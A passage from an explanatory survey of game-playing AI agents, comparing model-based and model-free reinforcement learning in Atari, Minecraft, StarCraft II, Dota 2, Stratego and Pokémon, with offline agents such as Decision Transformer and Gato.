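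BBF improved as its layers became wider, but the performance of the agent it was based on collapsed when that agent was given a larger network without BBF's other changes. DreamerV3 also scored higher and needed less play as its network grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters. Comparing a small model-free agent with a large model-based one is therefore a poor test of how much a learned model helps.

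EfficientZero makes only 1.2 training updates per decision, but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so the two train on similar amounts of stored data. With Rainbow's original settings, an agent would train on at most 800,000 stored steps in the whole test, about a nineteenth of the number of imagined steps in SimPLe.

*Tuning and test rules.* DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari to robot control. BBF's designers developed it on the same 26 games they used to test it, but on 29 other games it again matched DQN, which had played 500 times as much. Hafner and colleagues object that EfficientZero's score is hard to compare with DreamerV3's because EfficientZero ends games early during training to see more varied situations.

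The same agent can score differently in different papers. *DyMoDreamer* lists the world-model agent STORM at 126.7%, but *Mixture-of-World Models* reports only 114.2% from running the official code.

Learning a model doesn't necessarily take more computation either. BBF trains for ten hours per game on half a GPU, while EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores. But the world model in *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) trains in an hour and a half on one GPU.

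### More play narrows the lead

The best evidence that a learned model raises the score an agent can eventually reach comes from MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues built a model-free version with the same network size and amount of training, replacing MuZero's training targets with Q-learning targets and removing search from both training and play. In Ms. Pac-Man, this version matched the score of R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was far lower.

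This comparison is much cleaner than the table's, but it covers one game and changes several things at once. The model-free version lacked the model, the search that chose moves and the search that produced training targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the change in targets caused the gap, because Q-learning's targets are noisy and biased. If so, better model-free targets might also close it.

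Results across all 57 games suggest that MuZero's lead over model-free agents shrinks with experience. With 200 million frames per game, a version of MuZero that repeatedly searches its old games again had a median score of 731%, which was 70% higher than the 431% of the best model-free agent in the comparison. With 20 billion frames, MuZero's median was 2,041%, which was 6% higher than the 1,921% R2D2 reached with 37.5 billion. Badia and colleagues list slightly different scores, which make this last lead 23%. R2D2 didn't catch up completely, because MuZero's mean score was also about a quarter higher and it scored higher in 42 of the 57 games.

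The Atari evidence more strongly supports the claim that learned models reduce the experience an agent needs to play competently than the claim that they raise the level it can eventually reach. Agent57 beat the human benchmark in every game without planning in a model, while MuZero fell short of it in six. BBF shows that an agent can learn from little experience without imagined play or search, though it may need to learn to predict.

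Model-based agents don't seem to need planning during play to keep their advantage. After 200 million frames, DreamerV3 reached a median score of 830% without searching, compared with 693% for MuZero, which searched before every decision. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 can fail where rewards are hard to find. On the two-hour test, it scored 0 in Freeway, compared with 25.5 for BBF and 29.6 for the human.

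### Minecraft from scratch and from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test of learned models. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch, with simplified controls. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. Three model-free agents, including Rainbow, found none in the same number of steps.

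Before DreamerV3, OpenAI's VPT obtained diamonds in Minecraft without a world model, by imitating human players and then practising in the game. That took 720 graphics processors nine days, while DreamerV3, which learns a world model, used one for nine days. VPT used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, which are harder, so these numbers don't measure exactly how much computation the world model saved.

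The difference between price and limit disappears if an agent can't gather more experience. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game until the final test. Training has three phases:

1. A large transformer learns to predict the next frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
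2. The same network learns to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks that lead toward a diamond.
3. The policy practises in the predicted video and learns from the predicted rewards. A penalty keeps it close to the imitation policy.

In the third phase, the agent can learn the results of actions that no recorded player took in that situation, which it can't learn from replay. The predictions also have to be accurate, so a person tested them by attempting 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and succeeded in 14. The model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason.

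In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. An imitation agent based on Gemma 3, a model already trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the predicted video improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially at the hardest stages, and made the agent faster. Training the world model helped even without this practice, since imitation worked better with the world model's features than with Gemma 3's.

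The model can do most of its learning from video without records of the players' actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions improved at least 85% as much as they did with actions for all of them. Video without recorded actions is far more plentiful, so this makes training data even easier to obtain.

The agents without a world model in this experiment all learned by imitation. None used Q-learning or another model-free method to learn from the rewards in the recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a method would perform with the same 2,541 hours. During the test, Dreamer 4 was given a fixed list of prompts specifying which item to obtain next, so it didn't work out the steps to a diamond by itself.

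## StarCraft, Dota and Stratego without explicit planning

Dreamer 4 used a learned model to practise Minecraft. The best-known agents for StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego had no such model and didn't search for their moves, although these games seem to demand more planning than Atari. In StarCraft II, each player runs an economy, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, all in real time. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map for about 45 minutes. In the board game Stratego, each player hides the ranks of their 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag.

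### Why search is hard in these games

| Game | Decisions per game | Choices per decision | Hidden from the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | about 150 | about 250 | nothing |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10²⁶ | enemy units out of sight |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | the map away from the team's own units |
| Stratego | often hundreds | up to 3,600 | the ranks of the opponent's pieces |

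A Dota 2 agent that acts on every fourth frame makes seven or eight decisions a second. With 8,000 choices for each decision, a single hero has about 2 × 10²⁷ possible sequences of seven actions, so even a search that ignores nearly all of them looks less than a second ahead.

Hidden information causes a different problem. The value of a Stratego position depends on what the opponent believes, whereas the value of a chess position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. Suppose a Stratego player advances an unknown piece toward the opponent's 8. If the player only does this with the 10, the strongest piece, the opponent should always retreat, so the player could also drive the 8 away with a weak piece. If the player bluffs too often, the opponent should capture the piece. The value of the bluff therefore depends on how often the player would make it, which a search from the true position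 can't determine.

Poker programs deal with this by tracking every hand a player could hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, but there are more than 10³³ ways to arrange a player's pieces in Stratego (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*).

### AlphaStar: imitation first

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II with a recurrent network, an LSTM, which can retain information about an enemy building observed minutes earlier. The network chooses each action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before observing the game again. It therefore doesn't have to compare all 10²⁶ possible actions.

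In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained their network to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games. The network also received a summary of each player's strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units the player made. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players.

The agent then learned by playing, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, and in some games it received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

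These additions address an exploration problem like the one in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance to discover that aircraft are useful, but human games show that the strategy exists.

### A league that looks for weaknesses

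Ordinary self-play can go in circles, where strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained AlphaStar in a league with three kinds of agent:

- *Main agents* are the ones meant to play people. They play against each other and against saved copies of every agent in the league.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the main agents and try to find their weaknesses.
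- *League exploiters* look for strategies that beat everyone in the league.

An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. Once it beats the main agents reliably, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation network, so it can look for another weakness.

Main agents play difficult opponents more often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p. With p set to 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time get weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they appear in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

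AlphaStar's league had 12 learning agents and saved almost 900 players in 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. So the main agents mostly improved instead of cycling through the same strategies.

### Speed limits and Battle.net ratings

A computer can win at StarCraft II by acting faster than any person, so AlphaStar was limited to at most 22 different actions in five seconds. It reacted about 110 milliseconds after receiving an observation and waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. It also had to move a camera around the map, as people do.

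Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, the game's three races. All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

An earlier version had beaten two professionals 10–0 in December 2018, but under easier conditions. It saw the whole map without moving a camera, had looser limits on its actions, and played only one race on one map. A prototype with a camera then lost a game to one of the same professionals. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says the later tests took place under "professionally approved conditions". Dario Wünsch, the professional who approved them, is also an author of the paper. He considered the final version fair and its control precise but not superhuman, and he noticed that it sometimes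 missed things when he attacked in several places.

Speed doesn't seem to explain AlphaStar's strength. Agents trained with looser action limits were weaker, perhaps because they spent their training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. The imitation agent did worse with the camera, beating the game's Elite bot 87% of the time with it and 96% without it.

### What human data and the league added

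Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with one race on one map to measure the effect of each part of the training. They rated agents on a scale where an agent that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
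| The same with human strategy summaries | 1,540 |
| The same with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same with league exploiters | 1,824 |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's Very Easy bot, which is rated 418. Much of AlphaStar's strategic knowledge therefore came from people. Reinforcement learning greatly improved on that knowledge, but only while training kept human strategies in use.

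The league mainly kept the agent from forgetting how to beat its past versions. Plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against past players. But the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture.

### OpenAI Five: no human games, but a detailed reward

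Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five without imitating human games (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Five copies of one network control the five heroes. The network has 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM, and takes about 16,000 numbers describing the game as input at every step.

OpenAI Five learned with PPO, the model-free method used in Craftax. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training took ten months and used up to 172,800 processors to run games, with up to three million time steps in each batch.

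The agent's designers built human knowledge into its reward. A win earned 5 points, but the agent also earned points for collecting gold, gaining experience and destroying buildings, and lost a point whenever a hero died. Each team's reward was reduced by the other team's. A small-scale agent rewarded only for winning still learned to beat a scripted bot consistently, but it needed much more training.

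### From a discount factor to minutes of play

In a 45-minute game, a decision may pay off many minutes later. To show how far ahead such rewards still matter in training, Berner and colleagues convert the discount factor γ into a time horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the time between decisions. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and the agent acts every fourth frame, so T is 4/30 = 0.133 seconds. The rest of the formula is the sum of the weights on all future rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99926, this sum is 1/0.00074, or about 1,350 decisions. Multiplying by T gives 180 seconds, or three minutes.

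Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but they count less the later they arrive. Ten minutes contain 4,500 decisions, so a reward ten minutes away has a weight of γ⁴⁵⁰⁰.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99778 | 1 minute | 0.004% |
| 0.99926 | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 49% |
| 0.99996 | 56 minutes | 84% |

During training, OpenAI Five's horizon grew from one minute to 14 minutes. In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose with the horizon up to 12 minutes, the longest they tried.

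They take this as evidence that the agent can learn actions that help it 6 to 12 minutes later. The agent could learn these without predicting what happens in between, just as Q-learning learned its values in the treasure corridor without forecasting the rooms ahead.

### The world champions and the public

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Over four days that month, anyone could play against it online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that human players abandoned, sometimes before play began. It won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

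Berner and colleagues let the public play against the agent to see whether creative opponents could consistently exploit it. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 won a total of 42 games. If the wins had been random, nearly all would have gone to different teams, so some teams must have been unusually strong or have found strategies that worked more than once.

The matches used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of 117 and some items unavailable. Ordinary code, not the network, decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve. Vinyals and colleagues list these simplifications as differences from AlphaStar, and add that OpenAI Five didn't have to use a camera.

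Berner and colleagues reply that the agent received only information that people could also get, though it received it all at once while a person has to click around the map. They don't think this biased the comparison much. They also expect the agent would play better if the network made the decisions that are now scripted. The agent's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, and a typical person takes about 250 to respond to something they see, so reflexes gave it at most a small advantage over ordinary players.

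OpenAI Five did use search when the teams chose their heroes. The 17 heroes allow 4,900,896 pairs of teams, and the network estimated the chance of winning for each pair. A program then chose each hero using minimax, a search that assumes the opponent makes the best reply. In the first game against OG, the estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. The agent's own estimate may be wrong, but it suggests that some of its advantage came from explicit look-ahead before play started.

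### DeepNash and the problem of going in circles

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that existing search methods couldn't handle Stratego. Their agent, DeepNash, doesn't search during training or play. It learns how to arrange and move its pieces from self-play alone.

Self-play has to find a strategy that an opponent can't exploit, which usually requires some randomness. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. The only safe strategy is to choose at random, with equal chances of heads and tails. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary learning tends to circle around this equilibrium. When the first player favours heads, the second learns to show tails,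 then the first switches to tails, and so on.

DeepNash's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, stops the circling by changing the payoffs. A player who chooses action *a* with probability π(a) pays the opponent

η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where π_ref is a reference policy and η sets the size of the payment. This makes it expensive to move far from the reference, so learning settles at a fixed point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. With η at 0.2 and both players starting almost entirely on heads, the fixed points are:

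| Round | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

In Stratego, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website and ranked third there. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs.

The network gives every legal move some probability, so an agent that samples its moves occasionally plays a terrible one. If the chance of a blunder is 0.1% per move, an opponent who makes 500 harmless waiting moves has a 39% chance of seeing one. Perolat and colleagues therefore trained the agent to drop low-probability moves, and added filters during play to remove the remaining obvious mistakes.

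### How strong was DeepNash?

Perolat and colleagues describe Gravon as the largest online platform for Stratego, with some of the strongest players. Sokota and colleagues dispute that the test showed top-level play. They write that most players had left Gravon by then and only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

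At the 2023 world championship, players who knew they were facing DeepNash did better against it. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between DeepNash and their own program, but DeepMind answered that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Stratego with search

The program built by Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos, makes search possible in Stratego by guessing the hidden pieces. Before each move, it takes four steps:

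1. A *belief network*, trained on self-play games, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward up to 40 moves from these arrangements, with its policy network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's value estimates for the positions it reaches.
4. It raises the probability of moves that did well, as in one step of training, and draws its move from the new probabilities.

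Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. He knew it wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

Search contributed less to this strength than one might expect:

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network only | 2,095 | 0.004 |
| With search | 2,218 | 1.26 |
| With search, random guesses about hidden pieces | 2,148 | 1.07 |
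| With search, no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 | 1.26 |

The gain of 123 points corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the network alone. In Go, search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's network. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because luck and randomness in Stratego shrink rating differences. Ataraxos's search also imitates only one training step, so its benefit is limited however long it runs.

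The last row shows that search can weaken play. Ataraxos plays out each line as if the opponent chose moves using Ataraxos's own network. Without a penalty to keep it close to its original policy, it learns to exploit that simulated opponent and plays far worse against others.

The best evidence for play without search comes from Barrage Stratego, a version of the bluffing game with eight pieces per player. The policy network alone won 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked players, including Niemeijer, whom it beat by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. Search made the program stronger, and it then beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent.

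Ataraxos also cost far less, under $8,000 compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Greater computing power therefore can't account for most of the progress since DeepNash, and search accounts for only part of it. Much of the rest must come from better self-play training.

### A newer agent without a league

The most recent strong agent of this kind plays Generals.io, an online strategy game. Players expand over a grid, collect armies and try to capture the enemy's general, whose location is hidden at first. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters for seven days on four graphics cards. It learned only from wins and losses, without human games, a league or past opponents. Early in training, the two generals were placed close together so that even random play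 sometimes captured one, and the distance grew as the agent improved.

The agent, a learned policy network, ranked first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the public server. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a program with explicit, hand-written planning. On every turn, Human.exe goes through about thirty kinds of plan, using graph algorithms to gather armies and to estimate where hidden ones have gone.

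The Generals.io result shows that games with hidden information and hundreds of turns don't always require a league or human data. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so the result doesn't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without either.

Similar agents play racing games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases of unexpected machine behaviour, lists the 2022 Gran Turismo agent among those that discovered new strategies. But racing tests control and timing more than long-term strategy.

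### Behaviour that looked like a plan

Some of these agents' play would normally count as planning in a person. DeepNash once chased an opponent's 8 with a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up a Spy, the only piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash did not capture a 6 with its 9, presumably because doing so would have revealed the 9.

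Neither choice requires predicting what the opponent is thinking. Over billions of games, opponents were cautious around pieces that moved like a 10, so training made such moves more likely. Perolat and colleagues use words like "deception" only to describe how the play looks to a person.

OpenAI Five offers more direct evidence. Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from the LSTM's activations, whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the prediction for one tower rose as two heroes attacked it, then fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. The activations contain information about what the agent is likely to do next. But nobody edited them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent's routes, so this information may not affect what the agent does.

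The Generals.io agent seems to represent the enemy general's location before it can see it. After the agent has met the enemy but before it has found the general, one of its attention heads attends most strongly to the 3-by-3 block of the map containing the general 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This is knowledge of the game's current hidden state, not a prediction of the future, and Straka and colleagues haven't shown that the agent uses it.

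OpenAI Five also showed signs of shortsightedness. Early in training, it sought large group fights instead of collecting resources for later. It won quickly when these fights went well, but had no way to recover when they didn't. More training largely corrected this, and the final agent avoided fights and collected resources when it was behind. It still used powerful abilities sooner than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. This could be poor foresight, but it could also be better judgement, since the agent was beating those players.

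Winning doesn't rule out hidden weaknesses. KataGo was far stronger than any human player when the cyclic attack beat it, and AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents had no chance to look for a similar weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated play. Ataraxos has passed a harder test of this kind in full Stratego, but only with its search switched on.

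## Agents trained offline on recorded play, from Decision Transformer to Gato

AlphaStar imitated recorded human games before it improved by playing. Other agents learn only from recordings, an approach researchers call offline training. They can't try an action to see what happens, so they have to learn good play from what others did. Many are transformers that treat a game as a sequence and learn to predict its next item, much as a language model does with text.

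Ordinary Q-learning works badly offline because its targets use the highest estimated value in the next state, which may belong to an action missing from the recordings. If the network overestimates such an action, an agent that learns by playing will try it and correct the estimate, but an offline agent gets no such correction. A common remedy is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps the estimated values of unrecorded actions low.

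### A game written as a sequence

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, do without value estimates altogether. They write each recorded game, or trajectory, as

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

where s is a state and a is an action. R_t is the *return-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end of the game. If the rewards in a three-step game are 1, 3 and 2, the returns-to-go are 6, 5 and 2. The program calculates them after the game is over, so each one contains information about the future that the player didn't have.

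The transformer reads the last K steps (30 in most of the Atari tests) and learns to predict each recorded action from everything before it. When the actions are separate choices, such as joystick directions, the loss is

l = −(1/K) · Σ log p(a_t | earlier steps, R_t, s_t)

The loss is the cross-entropy used to train AlphaGo Zero, with all the target probability on the recorded action. It doesn't penalise bad play, so if a recorded player made a terrible move, the network is trained to predict it. But terrible moves usually come after a low return-to-go, so the network learns to associate the two.

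### Asking for a high return

Suppose a game has three rooms, each with a left and a right chest, and the player may open one chest per room. The recordings contain three games:

| Chests opened | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| left, right, left | 1, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 2 |
| right, right, right | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| left, left, left | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |

To play well, the user asks the trained network for a return of 6:

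1. In room 1 the target is 6. The only recorded game with that return-to-go opened the left chest, so the network does too. It receives 1 point, and the program lowers the target to 5.
2. In room 2 the target is 5, which goes with the right chest. The reward is 3, and the target falls to 2.
3. In room 3 the target is 2, which goes with the left chest. The reward is 2, and the game ends with 6 points.

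If the user asks for a score of 3 instead, the network opens the left or right chest in room 1 with equal probability, because one recorded game with each choice scored 3. The same network can therefore play well or badly on request. It never predicts what a chest contains, since the program adjusts the target using the reward the agent received.

Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on four Atari games, using 500,000 steps recorded while a DQN agent was training. The scores in the table are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100.

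| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation without returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Decision Transformer is competitive with CQL in every game except Qbert. It leads in Breakout, but its score there varied by almost 100 points between runs, so the lead is uncertain.

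To test whether Decision Transformer simply imitates the best recorded games, Chen and colleagues trained a plain imitator on only the best 10% of the data. In simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, the imitator did just as well, averaging 56.7 to Decision Transformer's 56.1. With the small Atari dataset, the imitator scored only 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong. Weak games therefore seem to teach Decision Transformer something useful when data is scarce, even though the user never asks it for weak play.

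Returns-to-go also help when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. In one test, the agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door, and scores only if it took the key. After training on 10,000 games played at random, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL, a Q-learning method, 13.3%. Q-learning has to pass the reward back one step at a time, while the return-to-go links taking the key directly to the final result. Imitating only the successful games worked about as well as Decision Transformer, at 95.1%.

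### Trajectory Transformer predicts states and searches

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a similar network, Trajectory Transformer, to predict the states and rewards as well as the actions. That makes it a world model, and the agent searches with it before acting. The method is *beam search*, which language models also use to find likely sentences:

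1. From the current state, generate several likely actions, each with its predicted next state, reward and return-to-go.
2. Score each sequence by its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return-to-go at its end.
3. Keep the best few sequences, extend each of them by another step, and repeat.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the state that actually follows.

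Janner and colleagues controlled simulated robots with the Trajectory Transformer, which chooses actions by searching over predicted trajectories. Its predictions of a walking humanoid still resembled the real motion after 100 steps. On nine standard robot datasets, its average score was 78.9, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for Decision Transformer, so the search added little. It could also take several seconds to choose an action.

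### One network for many games

Asking for a high return requires knowing what counts as high, which differs from game to game. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, have the network predict the return-to-go itself and then shift the prediction upward:

new P(R) ∝ P(R) · exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

The returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100, and κ is 10. If the network gives a return of 20 a probability of 80% and a return of 50 a probability of 20%, the formula multiplies the odds of the higher return by e^2.5, or about 12, which raises its probability to 75%. Returns to which the network assigns a probability near zero stay unlikely.

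Lee and colleagues trained one network with 200 million parameters on 4.1 billion recorded steps from 41 Atari games. The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of training, from beginner to expert. The network reached 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the results, while the recordings averaged 101%. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games, but agents trained on a single game were still stronger. The results come from only one training run.

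DeepMind's Gato covers a much wider range of tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single 1.2-billion-parameter transformer on 604 tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They converted images, text, button presses and joint movements into one stream of tokens. The loss counts only text and actions, so Gato doesn't learn to predict what it will observe next.

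At the start of a task, Gato receives part of a successful demonstration to indicate what to do. It doesn't take returns as input. Its game and robot data come mostly from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, and Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert's performance. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached that level in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven the experts that supplied the recordings were below human level. The gap suggests that Gato was too small for so many tasks at once.

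Neither project settled whether learning many games helps an agent learn a new one. Training on other games helped Lee and colleagues' network learn five unfamiliar Atari games, but gave a smaller version of Gato no advantage in Boxing.

### Learning Minecraft from video

Most video of people playing games doesn't show which buttons they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) worked around this in Minecraft:

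1. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of this play for training.
2. They trained an *inverse dynamics model* to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. The model labelled 70,000 hours of online video with actions.
4. A network with half a billion parameters learned to imitate those actions from past frames alone.

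Inferring what a player has already done is far easier than predicting what they will do. If the next frame shows an open inventory, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of labelled play would have been enough.

The imitation network could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Training it further to imitate people building houses raised its rate 213-fold, and it began to make stone tools.

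The agent made diamond tools only after reinforcement learning in the game. After 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, it obtained diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit obtained diamonds in 15% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. An agent that practised without first imitating people earned almost no reward. A penalty for moving away from the imitated policy was also essential, as it was for AlphaStar. Without the penalty, the agent forgot later skills while it practised earlier ones.

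### Pokémon and generalist agents in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent results come from competitive Pokémon, where two players choose moves at the same time and hide much of their teams from each other. Battles can last more than a hundred turns. For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of 475,000 human battles from the website Pokémon Showdown. The recordings show only what a spectator saw, so the researchers reconstructed what each player knew at every turn.

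Their transformers, with up to 200 million parameters, read the whole battle so far and choose a move without search. Training also includes a critic, which learns from one-step targets much like those of Q-learning. In the version used for the best agent, the policy copies a recorded move only if its advantage is positive:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − average of Q(h, a′) over the policy's own moves a′

Here h is the network's summary of the battle so far. This lets the policy learn from weak players' good moves while ignoring their bad ones.

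The network trained only on human battles had an estimated 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. The researchers then added millions of recordings of their own agents playing each other with deliberately unusual teams. This raised the estimate to 64–80%, compared with 74–90% for the strongest human players, and put the best agent in the top 10% of active players, with a peak global rank of 31 in one version. The agent matched Foul Play, the strongest search program for the game, in two versions and beat it in the two with the longest battles.

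In these tests, which ended in March 2025, the agents sometimes began to make senseless moves in long battles, especially against rare teams or strategies. Imitation in general has this problem, because a small mistake leads to a position that is rarer in the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. *Porimon* (2026), which describes a Pokémon agent based on a language model, also criticises offline agents for handling unfamiliar cases badly. Its own agent looks up game information and calculates damage before choosing a move. That agent beat PokéLLMon, an older language-model agent, but Grigsby and colleagues' best agents also beat PokéLLMon easily, so the results don't show whether *Porimon*'s agent is stronger than theirs.

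Agents that play many games are less proven. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 500 million parameters on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos included an on-screen picture of the player's controller, from which software could read the buttons with 96% accuracy. NitroGen takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. Without extra training, it completed some of the 30 tasks in a test drawn from ten commercial games. Most of the tasks lasted a few minutes. When trained on limited data from an unfamiliar game, it did up to 52% better than a network trained from scratch.

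Giving NitroGen more past frames didn't help. Magne and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the first image shows what to do, so the test barely measures memory or long-term planning. The test software also pauses the game while the network computes.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, trained a keyboard-and-mouse agent on more than 500 billion tokens. The agent had about twice the success rate of the previous best agent on open-world Minecraft tasks and came close to first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D web games. *Cortex* (2026), in a review of such agents, describes Google's SIMA 2, which combines the Gemini language model with an agent that follows instructions in unfamiliar 3D worlds. SIMA 2 goes beyond offline training by also improving from its own experience.

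More labelled video may soon be available. *D2E* (2025) trained a single inverse dynamics model on several games and tested it on Battlefield 6, a game not in its training data. The model identified 63% of key presses, about as many as a model trained on Battlefield 6 alone.

### When a lucky gamble looks like skill

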